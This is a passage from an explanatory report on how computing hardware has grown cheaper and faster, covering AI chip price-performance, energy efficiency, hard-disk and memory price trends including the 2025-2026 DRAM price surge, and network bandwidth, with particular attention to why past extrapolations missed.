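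Computing per dollar grew faster for graphics processors (GPUs), at 1.39x a year before 2015 and 1.21x a year after. To combine the two kinds of chip into one index, Coyle and Hampton needed to know how much of the world's computing each one did. No good data existed, so they tried three assumptions. If GPUs' share had grown slowly to 5%, computing per dollar grew 1.04x a year from 2015 to 2022, or 1.3x in total. If it had grown quickly to about half, computing per dollar grew 1.21x a year, or 3.8x in total. Both estimates use the same chips and prices and differ only in the weights, so a good index needs sales figures.

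### What AI chips cost, at launch and in the market

The simpler of two ways to track the price-performance of AI chips is to plot each chip at its release date, using its release price. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found in 2022 that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general (1.33x a year) and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning (1.40x). Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, put the rate at about 1.3x, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 1.32x. Comparing two flagship chips gives a higher rate of 1.6x a year, since Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

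The other way is to follow the money. Epoch AI estimated how many chips of 24 types were sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and what buyers paid for them, and calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over all the chip types sold in that quarter. This equals the average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending. Performance here is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets no extra credit. The fitted trend is 1.49x a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x.

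The two methods differ for several reasons besides the years they cover. A launch-price chart gives each chip one point at its release date, whether it sold a thousand units or a million, but buyers take longer to switch. The H100 came out in 2022 and still accounted for 71% of spending in the third quarter of 2024. Prices also change after launch. In Epoch AI's sales series, the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which made the same chip 25% better value after inflation. The two kinds of chart may also price different things. In some launch-price work, Epoch AI has divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, whereas its sales series counts only the chip or the module it sits on. Finally, charts of peak 32-bit speed, such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, leave out what newer chips gain from shorter number formats.

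### A smooth rate made of steps

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show how unevenly the gains arrived. The table's index is the spending-weighted average, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. The last column is the share of spending that went to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Blackwell share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
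| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

The average barely moved while nearly everyone was buying the same chip, and no quarter was typical of the 1.49x trend. The index rose only 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 1.40x a year. The fitted line is steeper because it gives the most weight to the low values at the start and the high values at the end, so a step in the middle exaggerates the slope.

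A shorter fit would have been much worse. Epoch AI's calculation gives about 1.19x a year if repeated on only the eight quarters of 2023 and 2024, and about 1.83x on only those of 2024 and 2025. Over five years, these rates predict gains of 2.4x and 20x. Both annual rates lie outside the published interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. That interval comes from resampling the twelve quarters, so it doesn't account for whether the next generation of chips comes early or late.

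Growth rates are steadier over longer periods. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300, the newer of its two main Blackwell products, costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar in nine years, or 1.49x a year. The match with the three-year fit is partly luck, but it suggests that the 2025 surge made up for the flat period before it and did not start a faster trend.

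Government policy also affected the average. The H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China under US export controls, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of spending in early 2025 and lowered the average for that quarter by about 9%. A forecaster working from the chips' specifications would have missed this drop.

### From the cost of a transistor to the price of a computation

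People often expect computing to get cheaper because transistors do, but several other things affect the price:

price per unit of speed = cost per transistor × transistors per unit of speed × (total cost / transistor cost) × (price / total cost)

The cost per transistor is the price of a finished wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips, divided by the number of working transistors on it. When each new process doubled the density, factories could charge much more for a wafer and each transistor would still get cheaper. TSMC's 2-nanometre process increases density by a factor of only about 1.15, so if the share of working chips stays the same, each transistor costs more when the wafer price rises by over 15%. Cost per transistor can therefore stop falling while density is still improving.

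Computing can get cheaper even if the cost per transistor stops falling, because shorter number formats and specialised instructions have cut the number of transistors needed for a given speed. In Nvidia's chips, these gains were much larger than those from manufacturing, so flat transistor costs would have removed only a small part of the past improvement. Flat costs matter more for future improvement, because number formats can hardly get any shorter.

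Logic transistors are also only part of the cost of an AI chip. The most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor, so rising memory prices in 2025 and 2026 pushed up the cost of AI chips regardless of what happened to logic transistors.

The last factor in the formula is the seller's margin, which can change quickly without any change in engineering. If a chip sells for four times what it costs to make, the seller can halve the price, doubling performance per dollar, and still make a profit. Competition has had this kind of effect before. Coyle and Hampton show that the performance-adjusted price of renting computers from Amazon's cloud service fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a new competitor entered the UK market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Anyone extrapolating from 2014 would have mistaken the effect of one company's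 arrival for a permanent trend.

Margins also explain much of why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap in the data. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 nearly 1.9 times as much. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high margin. Google and Amazon design their chips for their own data centers, so there was no outside sale price, and Epoch AI instead used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably have had to pay considerably more, and a customer who rents the chips by the hour also pays Google's or Amazon's margin.

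Those two chips accounted for 5% of the spending in the last quarter of 2025 and 11% of the performance. If in-house chips take a larger share, the average will improve even if no chip gets better or cheaper. The average could also worsen. Google has started selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to base the TPU costs in *AI chip sales* on the average price that all TPU customers pay. TPUs will then look more expensive, although Google's own costs may not have changed.

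### Koomey's law and the energy per computation

The energy needed for a computation has fallen exponentially. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the electricity use of computers, and his colleagues estimated how many computations machines since the 1940s could do per kilowatt-hour. The resulting rule, Koomey's law, is usually quoted as a doubling about every 1.6 years until 2000 (1.54x a year) and about every 2.6 years since (1.31x a year). Over ten years, the older rate gives a gain of 76x and the newer one 14x.

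The end of Dennard scaling explains most of the slowdown. Under Dennard's rule, the energy to switch a transistor falls to about a third of its previous value with each generation, which would double efficiency every 1.3 years if a generation took two years. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, and doubling takes almost four years. The actual trend lies between the two because voltages fell more slowly than Dennard's rule required before 2000, and designers have since found other ways to save energy, such as doing less work per instruction.

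The energy efficiency of AI chips seems to be improving at about the same rate as that of computers in general since 2000. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview gives two inconsistent rates for leading chips, a gain of about 40% a year (a doubling every 2.1 years) and a doubling every 2.7 years. The overview's example supports the slower rate. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is 1.32x a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

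Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning an AI chip. A chip that draws 1,000 watts all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $900 at 10 cents each, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. Energy efficiency matters more because it determines how much power a company needs for each dollar it spends on chips. If computing per dollar and computing per watt both grow about 1.32x a year, the power needed per dollar stays the same, as Epoch AI reports. If computing per dollar instead grows 1.49x a year, as in the sales series, the power needed per dollar rises about 13% a year.

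### Whether the trend held in 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year. Because estimates for later quarters were incomplete, that figure used sales only up to the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026. Performance per dollar rose only about 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, as Blackwell chips already had most of the market. If the H100 pattern repeats, growth will have been slow in 2026 until buyers moved to the next generation in large numbers. Higher memory prices would have slowed it further, and a series based on purchase prices would miss any rise in rental prices caused by a shortage.

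Shipments of Google's chips suggest the opposite. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter. If the price per chip rose by less than about 20%, buyers got more computing power per dollar.

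The way analysts measure performance could make a bigger difference than either of these. Peak operations per second doesn't account for memory speed or the links between chips, which often limit how fast a trained model can answer. By an Epoch AI index that includes them, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The money spent on the chips is the same in both cases, so the growth factor per dollar was almost 1.8 times larger for agent capacity than for peak speed. An accurate forecast of peak operations per dollar could therefore greatly underestimate how much agent capacity a dollar buys.

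## Memory and storage

Memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and memory and storage follow their own exponential trends. Computers store data mainly in three kinds of device. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash, also called NAND, keeps data without power and is used in phones and solid-state drives. Hard disks record data magnetically on spinning platters and cost the least per byte. All three became exponentially cheaper for decades, but some published forecasts for disks were off by far more than the chip industry's forecasts of clock speeds, which missed by a factor of ten.

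### Density, platters and Kryder's law

A disk's capacity is

capacity = areal density × recording area per surface × number of surfaces

where areal density is the number of bits on a square inch and each platter has two surfaces. Standard 3.5-inch drives all have the same width and length, so makers can raise capacity only through higher density or more platters. Extra platters also raise the cost, because each one needs its own pair of heads to read and write it. Higher density gives more capacity from the same parts, so the long fall in the price of storage depended mainly on density.

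The trend takes its name from Mark Kryder, who was chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate when Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* (2005) profiled him. Disk density had grown from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion, a 50-million-fold increase. The magazine called processor speed, doubling every 18 months, a snail's pace by comparison. Over those 49 years, however, disk density had doubled only every 1.9 years on average. It had kept pace with an 18-month doubling since 1990 and had beaten it for a few years around 2000. Kryder's law is usually stated as a doubling about every two years, which fits the whole period better than it fits the faster growth that made the law famous.

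### Why density surged and then slowed

Smaller magnetised spots give off weaker fields, so disk makers can increase density only if the heads can still read them. Engineers developed much more sensitive read heads in the 1990s, and density grew much faster. In 2005, Toshiba brought out the first drives with perpendicular recording, in which the magnetisation points into the platter instead of lying along it, so each bit takes up less of the surface. In *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* (2016), the science writer Brian Hayes argues that the surge needs more explanation than the slowdown, because density growth had returned to its pace of the 1970s and 1980s. Like the "cleverness" in Moore's early chips, better heads and perpendicular recording were gains that disk makers could not simply repeat.

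Heat sets the limit that came next. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and heat can flip a grain's magnetisation at random. The average time before a grain flips is roughly

t = t0 × e^(KV / kT)

where V is the grain's volume, K is how strongly the material resists flipping, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and t0 is about a billionth of a second. Designers aim for an exponent of about 60, which gives a lifetime of billions of years. Halving the grain's volume cuts the exponent to 30, and the average grain then flips within about three hours. Physicists call this the superparamagnetic limit.

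A material with a higher K would keep small grains stable, but an ordinary head is too weak to write on it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this with a laser in the head that heats each spot for less than a billionth of a second. The head magnetises the spot while it is hot and easy to change, and the spot becomes stable again as it cools.

HAMR took much longer to reach the market than its makers expected. David Rosenthal's *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (DSHR's Blog, 2016) discusses a 2008 Seagate roadmap that scheduled HAMR for 2009 and its successor, bit-patterned media, which gives each bit its own island of material, for 2013. In 2016 Seagate planned to ship HAMR drives in 2017, and the industry had moved bit-patterned media to 2021. By early 2019 Seagate's date for HAMR was 2020, according to Slashdot's *The Billion Dollar Bet on the Future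 of Magnetic Storage*. Large-scale shipments began in 2024, fifteen years after the date on the 2008 roadmap.

Rosenthal's explanation is that turning a laboratory demonstration into a mass product costs more as a technology gets closer to physical limits. The industry also had less money and less reason to hurry. Mergers left Western Digital and Seagate with more than 85% of the market in 2012, their revenues were flat or falling by 2016, and laptops were switching to flash.

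In the meantime, disk makers used stopgaps. They overlapped neighbouring tracks like roof tiles, which stores more data but makes it hard to rewrite one track without disturbing the next. They also filled drives with helium, which drags less on the platters than air and lets a drive hold more of them without overheating. The largest drives now have up to 11 platters.

Disk density fell behind schedule while still well below its estimated physical limit. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) cites an estimate that puts the limit well under 100 terabits per square inch. It calculates that if density grew 20% a year, disks in 2020 would still be 15 to 50 times below the limit. Earlier forecasts of the limit had been far too low. Engineers had at various times put the maximum at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and by about 2000 the best drives stored nearly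 a hundred times the highest of those figures.

### Scoring the forecasts of disk capacity

In 2005, Kryder forecast that hard drives would reach 1 terabit per square inch in about six years. They reached that density around 2016, about five years late. He also expected disks to replace flash in phones and cameras, but flash replaced disks.

Hayes made a bolder forecast in 2002. His drives had grown from 3 GB to 120 GB in five years, and he noted that if capacity doubled every year for another decade, a 120 TB drive would arrive by about 2012. The largest drives on sale in 2012 held 4 TB. By 2016 the extrapolation had reached about 2,000 TB, but the largest drives held 10 TB. Density was three orders of magnitude below the trend, a larger miss than for capacity, partly because makers had raised capacity by adding platters.

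Kryder and Kim's *After Hard Drives* (2009) assumed that density would grow 40% a year and concluded that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold about 40 TB in 2020 and cost about $40. PhysOrg's report on the paper, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gave the capacity as more than 14 TB. Both figures were far too high. Even in 2024, the largest 2.5-inch drives stored about 1 TB per platter, or 2 TB on two. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) put typical 2.5-inch drives at 500 GB per platter, so reaching 20 TB per platter by 2020 would have required growth of about 85% a year. Rosenthal and colleagues had recalculated the forecast in 2012 with growth of 20% a year and got 7 TB, which was still more than three times too high.

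In 2014, the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, an industry group, published a roadmap that projected hard-disk density would grow 30% a year. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by '25* reported that this could mean 10 terabits per square inch and 100 TB drives by 2025. The largest drive in January 2025 held 36 TB. Density fell further short, at about 2 terabits per square inch in Seagate's HAMR drives, according to Physics World's *Hot time for hard disks* (the article gives the figure in terabytes, but 2 terabytes is more than a whole disk surface holds). If capacity keeps growing about 1.14x a year, as it did in the decade to 2025, a 100 TB drive will arrive around 2033, eight years late.

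| Forecast | Growth assumed per year | Forecast | Largest drive | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes, 2002 for 2012 | 2.0x | 120 TB | 4 TB | 30x |
| Kryder and Kim, 2009 for 2020 | 1.4x | 40 TB | 2 TB (two platters, 2.5-inch) | 20x |
| Industry roadmap, 2014 for 2025 | 1.3x | 100 TB | 36 TB | 2.8x |
| Hayes, 2016, read off at January 2025 | 1.39x | 180 TB | 36 TB | 5x |
| IEEE roadmap, 2024 for 2025 | – | 40 TB | 36 TB | 1.1x |

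Hayes made the 2016 forecast in the table after his first had failed badly. He switched to a fifty-year baseline, over which density had grown tenfold about every seven years, and estimated that a 1,000 TB drive was about 15 years away, with "big error bars". The new forecast was better but still assumed growth more than twice as fast as what followed. The fifty-year average included the surge of the 1990s, which did not recur.

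In 2014, simply extrapolating the recent growth rate would have worked much better. The storage consultant Tom Coughlin estimated at the time that density was growing about 15% a year. At that rate, the 10 TB drives of 2014 would have grown to 40 TB by early 2025, compared with an actual 36 TB. But Hayes used the same method in 2002 and produced the worst forecast in the table. The recent rate in 2002 reflected a burst of new technology, whereas by 2014 the technology was mature and its replacement kept being delayed.

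The latest roadmap, from the engineering society IEEE, is much more modest. IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60-terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024) reports forecasts of 40 TB by 2025 and 60 TB by 2028, or growth of about 14% a year, which matches the past decade. The 40 TB forecast looked only a year or so ahead and relied on products that Seagate had already announced, so its accuracy is little evidence that the 2028 forecast will be accurate.

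Kryder and Kim set out to determine whether any solid-state technology would undercut disks by 2020, and they correctly predicted that none would. Flash cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disks in 2009 and still five to ten times as much in 2016. Both had become cheaper at similar rates, so the ratio between their prices was far more predictable than either price. Flash did overtake disks in capacity. Blocks and Files' *Micron's massive memory money making machine* (March 2026) reported strong sales of a 122 TB flash drive, about the capacity Hayes had projected for a 2012 disk.

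### What it costs to store data forever

Rosenthal was more interested in the cost of keeping data on disks than in the disks' capacity. Libraries and archives have to keep data indefinitely, which means replacing the disks every few years. For decades many people assumed that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever, because each replacement would cost so much less than the last.

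The assumption depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose an archive buys new disks every four years and prices fall by a fraction d each year. Ignoring interest and running costs, the total cost of all purchases, as a multiple of the first, is

total = 1 / (1 − (1 − d)^4)

| Price fall per year | Growth in capacity per dollar | Total cost of storing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67x | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.43x | 1.3 |
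| 20% | 1.25x | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.11x | 2.9 |
| 5% | 1.05x | 5.4 |

If the price of disk storage falls 30% to 40% a year, as it had for three decades, all future disks together cost less than a third as much as the first set. If it falls 10% a year, they cost nearly twice as much as the first set. Forecast errors also matter more when prices fall slowly. A fall of 30% a year instead of an expected 40% raises the total cost by about 14%, whereas a fall of 10% instead of an expected 20% raises it by about 70%.

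Rosenthal and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation that included running costs, the cost of moving data, and interest rates modelled on twenty years of US Treasury bonds. They calculated how much money an archive must set aside at the start to have a 98% chance of keeping its data for 100 years. As in the table, the required sum varies little around the old rates of price decline but rises steeply at low ones. They warned that they had not checked the model against real data, so this pattern is more trustworthy than the amounts.

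If the cost of a platter stays the same, density growth of 40% a year makes each bit only 29% cheaper, because the same cost is spread over 1.4 times as many bits. Writers on storage often treat this growth as a 40% fall in cost, a mistake that the middle column of the table also corrects.

### A forecast that held up

In 2014, Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, plotted disk prices per gigabyte for Rosenthal and projected them forward with annual falls of 20%, the rate in the industry's own roadmap, and 10%. Rosenthal checked the projections in *Patting Myself On The Back* (2017), also on DSHR's Blog, using the prices that the backup company Backblaze had paid for its drives. A gigabyte cost about 5 cents in 2013 and about half that in 2017, a fall of about 16% a year. A 10% annual fall would have brought the price to about 3.2 cents, and a 20% fall to 2 cents. The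 old rate of 30% to 40% would have brought it to between 0.6 and 1.2 cents, a quarter to half of the actual price.

This was a good forecast, but the test was not a hard one, because Rosenthal read the prices off a graph, they came from one bulk buyer, and the horizon was only three or four years. Unlike the capacity forecasts, Gupta and Rosenthal's started from the rate after the slowdown instead of the long-run average. It also treated the industry's roadmap as the optimistic end of a range, because such roadmaps had a record of overestimating progress.

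Rosenthal made a shakier claim from the same graph, that if the roadmap held, disks in 2020 would cost 130 to 300 times as much per byte as they would have if Kryder's law had continued. He put the gap at about seven times in 2014, so it could reach those figures by 2020 only if Kryder's law meant that prices halved every year. At the annual rate of 30% to 40% he usually quoted, the gap would have been roughly 15 to 80 times.

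### The Thai floods of 2011

The slowdown in the decline of disk prices was easy to misread because it coincided with the floods in Thailand in October 2011. The floods destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity to make disk drives, and prices roughly doubled almost immediately. In mid-2012 they were still about 60% above their pre-flood level. Rebuilding the factories was expensive, and the two remaining large makers also used the shortage to widen their profit margins. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, margins rose from about 6% to 16% at Western Digital and from 3% to 37% at Seagate.

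Prices then fell again as supply recovered, but they did not return to the old trend. The floods had raised prices only temporarily, and Gupta's graph shows that prices had begun to fall more slowly in 2010, a year before the floods. A forecaster in 2012 who blamed the floods for both changes would have wrongly expected the old rate of decline to resume once the factories reopened.

A price spike also adds more to the money an archive needs when disk prices are falling slowly. In another simulation, Rosenthal and colleagues doubled disk prices for one year. If prices otherwise fell quickly, the spike hardly affected the money needed, because the next fall soon made up for it. If prices fell slowly, the effect was large, especially when the spike came as the archive had to replace its disks.

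### Memory chips before 2025

DRAM growth slowed similarly. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the capacity of a memory chip quadrupled about every three years (1.59x a year), and capacity per dollar rose with it. Chip capacity then doubled about every two years (1.41x a year) until about 2010, and has grown more slowly since. The capacitor in each memory cell has to hold enough charge for the chip to read its bit reliably. As cells got narrower, manufacturers had to make the capacitors taller to keep that charge, which became harder with each generation. If chips had kept quadrupling every three years from the one-megabit chip of 1986, a chip in 2026 would hold about 100 terabits, roughly 6,000 times as much as the ordinary 16-gigabit chip of that year.

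AI Impacts, which surveyed the cost of computing, found the same pattern in prices. The price of DRAM fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020, but at the rate since 2010 a tenfold fall would take about 14 years, meaning that memory per dollar grew about 1.18x a year. Prices also swung widely around that trend, because memory makers tend to build too many factories in good years and too few in bad ones. In the boom of 2018, server memory reached about $1 per gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents for DRAM at other times.

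### The price reversal of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, DRAM prices began the steepest rise in the industry's history. The market research company TrendForce attributed it to cloud companies shifting from buying memory for AI training to buying it for large numbers of ordinary servers that run AI services. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported that manufacturers had almost no stock left. The trade site Evertiq published TrendForce's later figures in five 2026 reports: *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, *DRAM prices surge*, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, which covers third-quarter revenue. The prices are contract prices for conventional DRAM, which excludes the high-bandwidth memory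 in AI chips.

| Quarter | Change in contract price | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q3 | – | $41 billion |
| 2025 Q4 | +45% to 50% | $54 billion |
| 2026 Q1 | +93% to 98% | $97 billion |
| 2026 Q2 | +58% to 63% (forecast) | $155 billion |
| 2026 Q3 | +13% to 18% (estimate) | $193 billion |
| 2026 Q4 | +10% to 15% (forecast) | – |

Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives a rise of about 5.3x in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard type, rose by a similar 5.5x, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026).

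Almost none of the extra revenue came from selling more memory. Counterpoint Research, another market research company, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, grew only about 4% from the previous quarter, while revenue grew 24.5% over the same three months by TrendForce's figures. The flash figures are easier to compare because both cover a full year. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue rose around 400% while the number of bits sold rose 14%, so a bit of flash cost about 4.4 times as much as a year before.

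Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, nearly twice the 2018 peak for server memory and 7.6 times the 25 cents in the middle of the earlier range. That increase cancels about twelve years of price declines at the 2010s rate of 1.18x a year. Extrapolating the long-run trend to 2026 would have predicted a further decline, to a price nearly ten times too low.

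### Why prices can rise while the technology improves

Memory technology kept improving while prices rose. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) found that selling prices were rising in every category of DRAM while the cost of making each bit continued to fall. The difference between the two went to the manufacturers:

price per bit = production cost per bit / (1 − gross margin)

where the gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. Micron, one of the three large DRAM makers, had a gross margin of 36.8% in early 2025. By the summer of 2026 it was 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). In the formula, the price rises from 1.6 times the production cost to 7.7 times. That change alone would make memory 4.9 times as expensive even if the cost of production had stayed the same. Micron's quarterly revenue also rose almost fivefold in a year.

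By the same formula, prices would fall by almost 80% if margins returned to their early 2025 level, and a line fitted to the following years would greatly exaggerate the rate of technical progress. Production cost is therefore a much better guide to the technology, but manufacturers rarely publish it, so most long series use prices.

Margins can stay high for some time because supply reacts slowly. Memory makers need years to build a new factory, so in 2026 they could increase output mainly by moving existing lines to denser processes. Cloud companies were willing to pay much more because servers cannot run without memory. Other buyers were outbid. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%, and PC makers put smaller flash drives in mainstream models.

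The 2011 floods also drove up prices through a shortage, but that shortage began when disk makers lost factories while demand stayed the same. Prices came down as the factories reopened. In 2026 no memory factories were lost and output grew, but demand grew much faster. Ending this shortage therefore takes either new factories, which Counterpoint does not expect on a large scale before 2028, or a fall in demand. Prices also rose more than fivefold in the 2026 shortage, compared with a doubling after the floods.

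Forecasts of when prices will fall depend partly on who makes them. Micron, which profits from the shortage, expects supply to get even tighter in 2027 and 2028. By contrast, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, but only zero to 5% in each of the last two quarters. United Daily News (2026) reports that in TrendForce's main scenario, contract prices fall from the start of 2028 as supply grows and data center construction slows. In its pessimistic scenario, they start falling at the end of 2027.

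TrendForce's forecasts for the next quarter have been accurate. In February 2026 it predicted a rise of 90% to 95% for the first quarter, and the actual rise was 93% to 98%. But buyers and sellers have already begun negotiating contracts when TrendForce makes these forecasts, so this record doesn't show that it can predict when the cycle will turn.

For AI companies, the effect of memory prices on budgets may matter as much as the prices themselves. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that capital spending by the big cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with DRAM and flash accounting for 47% and then 68% of it. If 2025 spending is set at 100, memory takes 93 of 198 in 2026 and 202 of 297 in 2027. The amount left for processors, buildings and everything else falls from 105 to 95, even though total spending grows.

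## Network speed and the movement of data

Faster processors and larger memories help only if data reaches them in time, so engineers and investors have extrapolated network speeds too. "Bandwidth" can mean any of four quantities that have grown at different rates: the capacity of one optical fibre, the speed of a standard link between two machines, the connection a household can buy, and the traffic on the whole internet. The worst forecasting error concerned traffic, which many investors in the late 1990s believed was doubling about every 100 days when it was doubling about once a year.

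### How much one fibre can carry

An optical fibre carries data as light and can carry many wavelengths (colours) at once. In March 1996 the equipment maker Ciena announced a system with 16 wavelengths on one pair of fibres, according to Lightwave's *Three decades of innovation*. If each wavelength carried 2.5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), the usual top speed at the time, a fibre carried 40 Gbit/s. Galbi's *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of American telecommunications in the 1990s, describes a system due to ship in 2000 with 560 Gbit/s per fibre. That is growth of 1.9x a year.

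Growth then slowed. In *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (Optics & Photonics News, 2015), Peter Winzer of Bell Labs put the best commercial systems of 2013 at about 20 terabits per second (Tbit/s), a growth rate of 1.3x a year since 2000. Laboratory records were a poor guide to commercial capacity. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (2013) found that record capacity had grown tenfold every four years for forty years, or 1.78x a year. Applying that rate to the 560 Gbit/s system gives about 1,000 Tbit/s in 2013, fifty times the capacity of the best commercial systems.

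The slowdown has a physical cause. Information theory limits the capacity of a noisy channel to

capacity = 2 × bandwidth × log2(1 + signal / noise)

where bandwidth is the range of light frequencies in use and the 2 counts the two polarisations of light. The 2013 systems sent 200 Gbit/s in each 50 GHz slot, or 4 bits per second for every hertz, which in theory requires a signal only 3 times as strong as the noise. Sending 75 Tbit/s through the same range of frequencies would take 15 bits per hertz and a signal about 180 times as strong as the noise. Brighter light doesn't help beyond a certain point, because the glass itself starts to distort the signal.

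Winzer calculated that leading network operators would want 75 Tbit/s over 1,000 km by 2021 if traffic grew 20% a year, and by 2016 if it grew 60%. He called such systems fundamentally impossible, though he thought that using more of the spectrum could raise capacity about fivefold, which would be just enough. After that, operators need more fibres, or fibres with several cores. Simply laying fibres side by side adds capacity but doesn't lower the cost per bit. *Fiber-optic transmission and networking* (2018) also expected large-scale use of parallel paths over the following twenty years, but warned that extrapolating that far ahead is very uncertain.

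### Ethernet and other standard links

Ethernet is the usual way to connect computers within a building, and it increasingly links routers over longer distances. IEEE sets its speeds, so they rise in steps:

| Speed | Year of standard | Growth per year since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 1983 | – |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1995 | 1.2x |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1998 | 2.2x |
| 10 Gbit/s | 2002 | 1.8x |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2010 | 1.3x |
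| 400 Gbit/s | 2017 | 1.2x |
| 800 Gbit/s | 2024 | 1.1x |

Over the whole period the speed grew 1.3x a year. A trend fitted to the steps from 1995 to 2002 would have shown growth of 1.9x a year and predicted 10 Tbit/s around 2013. IEEE's working group planned to complete the next standard, 1.6 Tbit/s, in 2026. Forecasts over a year or two are much easier, because a committee publishes its schedule. Winzer wrote in 2015 that the 400 Gbit/s standard would come in late 2017, and IEEE approved it in December 2017.

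A standard's date is also a poor guide to when most people use it. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) reported in September 2026 that most demand for ports on international networks was at 100 Gbit/s, a standard from 2010. Data centers upgrade sooner. They have widely adopted 400 Gbit/s, according to RCR Wireless, and routers with 800 Gbit/s ports are arriving. InfiniBand, a rival type of link common in supercomputers and AI clusters, went from 100 Gbit/s in about 2014 to 800 Gbit/s in about 2025, or 1.2x a year.

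### Nielsen's law and the home connection

In 1998 Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in web design, proposed that a high-end home user's connection gets 50% faster each year. He based this on his own connections, starting with a 300 bit/s modem in 1984. POTs and PANs' *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* reports that he measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998 and 49% a year over the next decade. By 2013 he had a 58 Mbit/s connection, which works out to average growth of 52% a year since 1984.

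Few forecasts in computing have predicted a growth rate as accurately for as long as Nielsen's law. How well it predicted the speed itself depends on the starting point. Growth of 50% a year from the 1984 modem gives 38 Mbit/s in 2013, which puts Nielsen's actual connection a year ahead of the law. The same growth from his 128 kbit/s line of 1996 gives 126 Mbit/s, which puts it two years behind. The data also come from the connections of one man who was willing to pay for speed.

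Extrapolated from the 1984 modem, Nielsen's law gives 7.5 Gbit/s for 2026. *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (Knittle, 2016) found that the fastest plans on sale had grown closer to 60% a year. Knittle expected them to level off at about 5 Gbit/s until technology improved, because network companies rarely sell a plan faster than half a shared line's capacity, and the best lines of 2016 carried 10 Gbit/s. Cable companies are now installing equipment that supports up to 8.5 Gbit/s, an executive at the equipment maker Harmonic told SCTE Broadband (2026). By Knittle's rule, that allows a plan of about 4 Gbit/s, roughly half of what Nielsen's law gives. Some fibre companies sell 8 or 10 Gbit/s, so the law still holds for the fastest connections.

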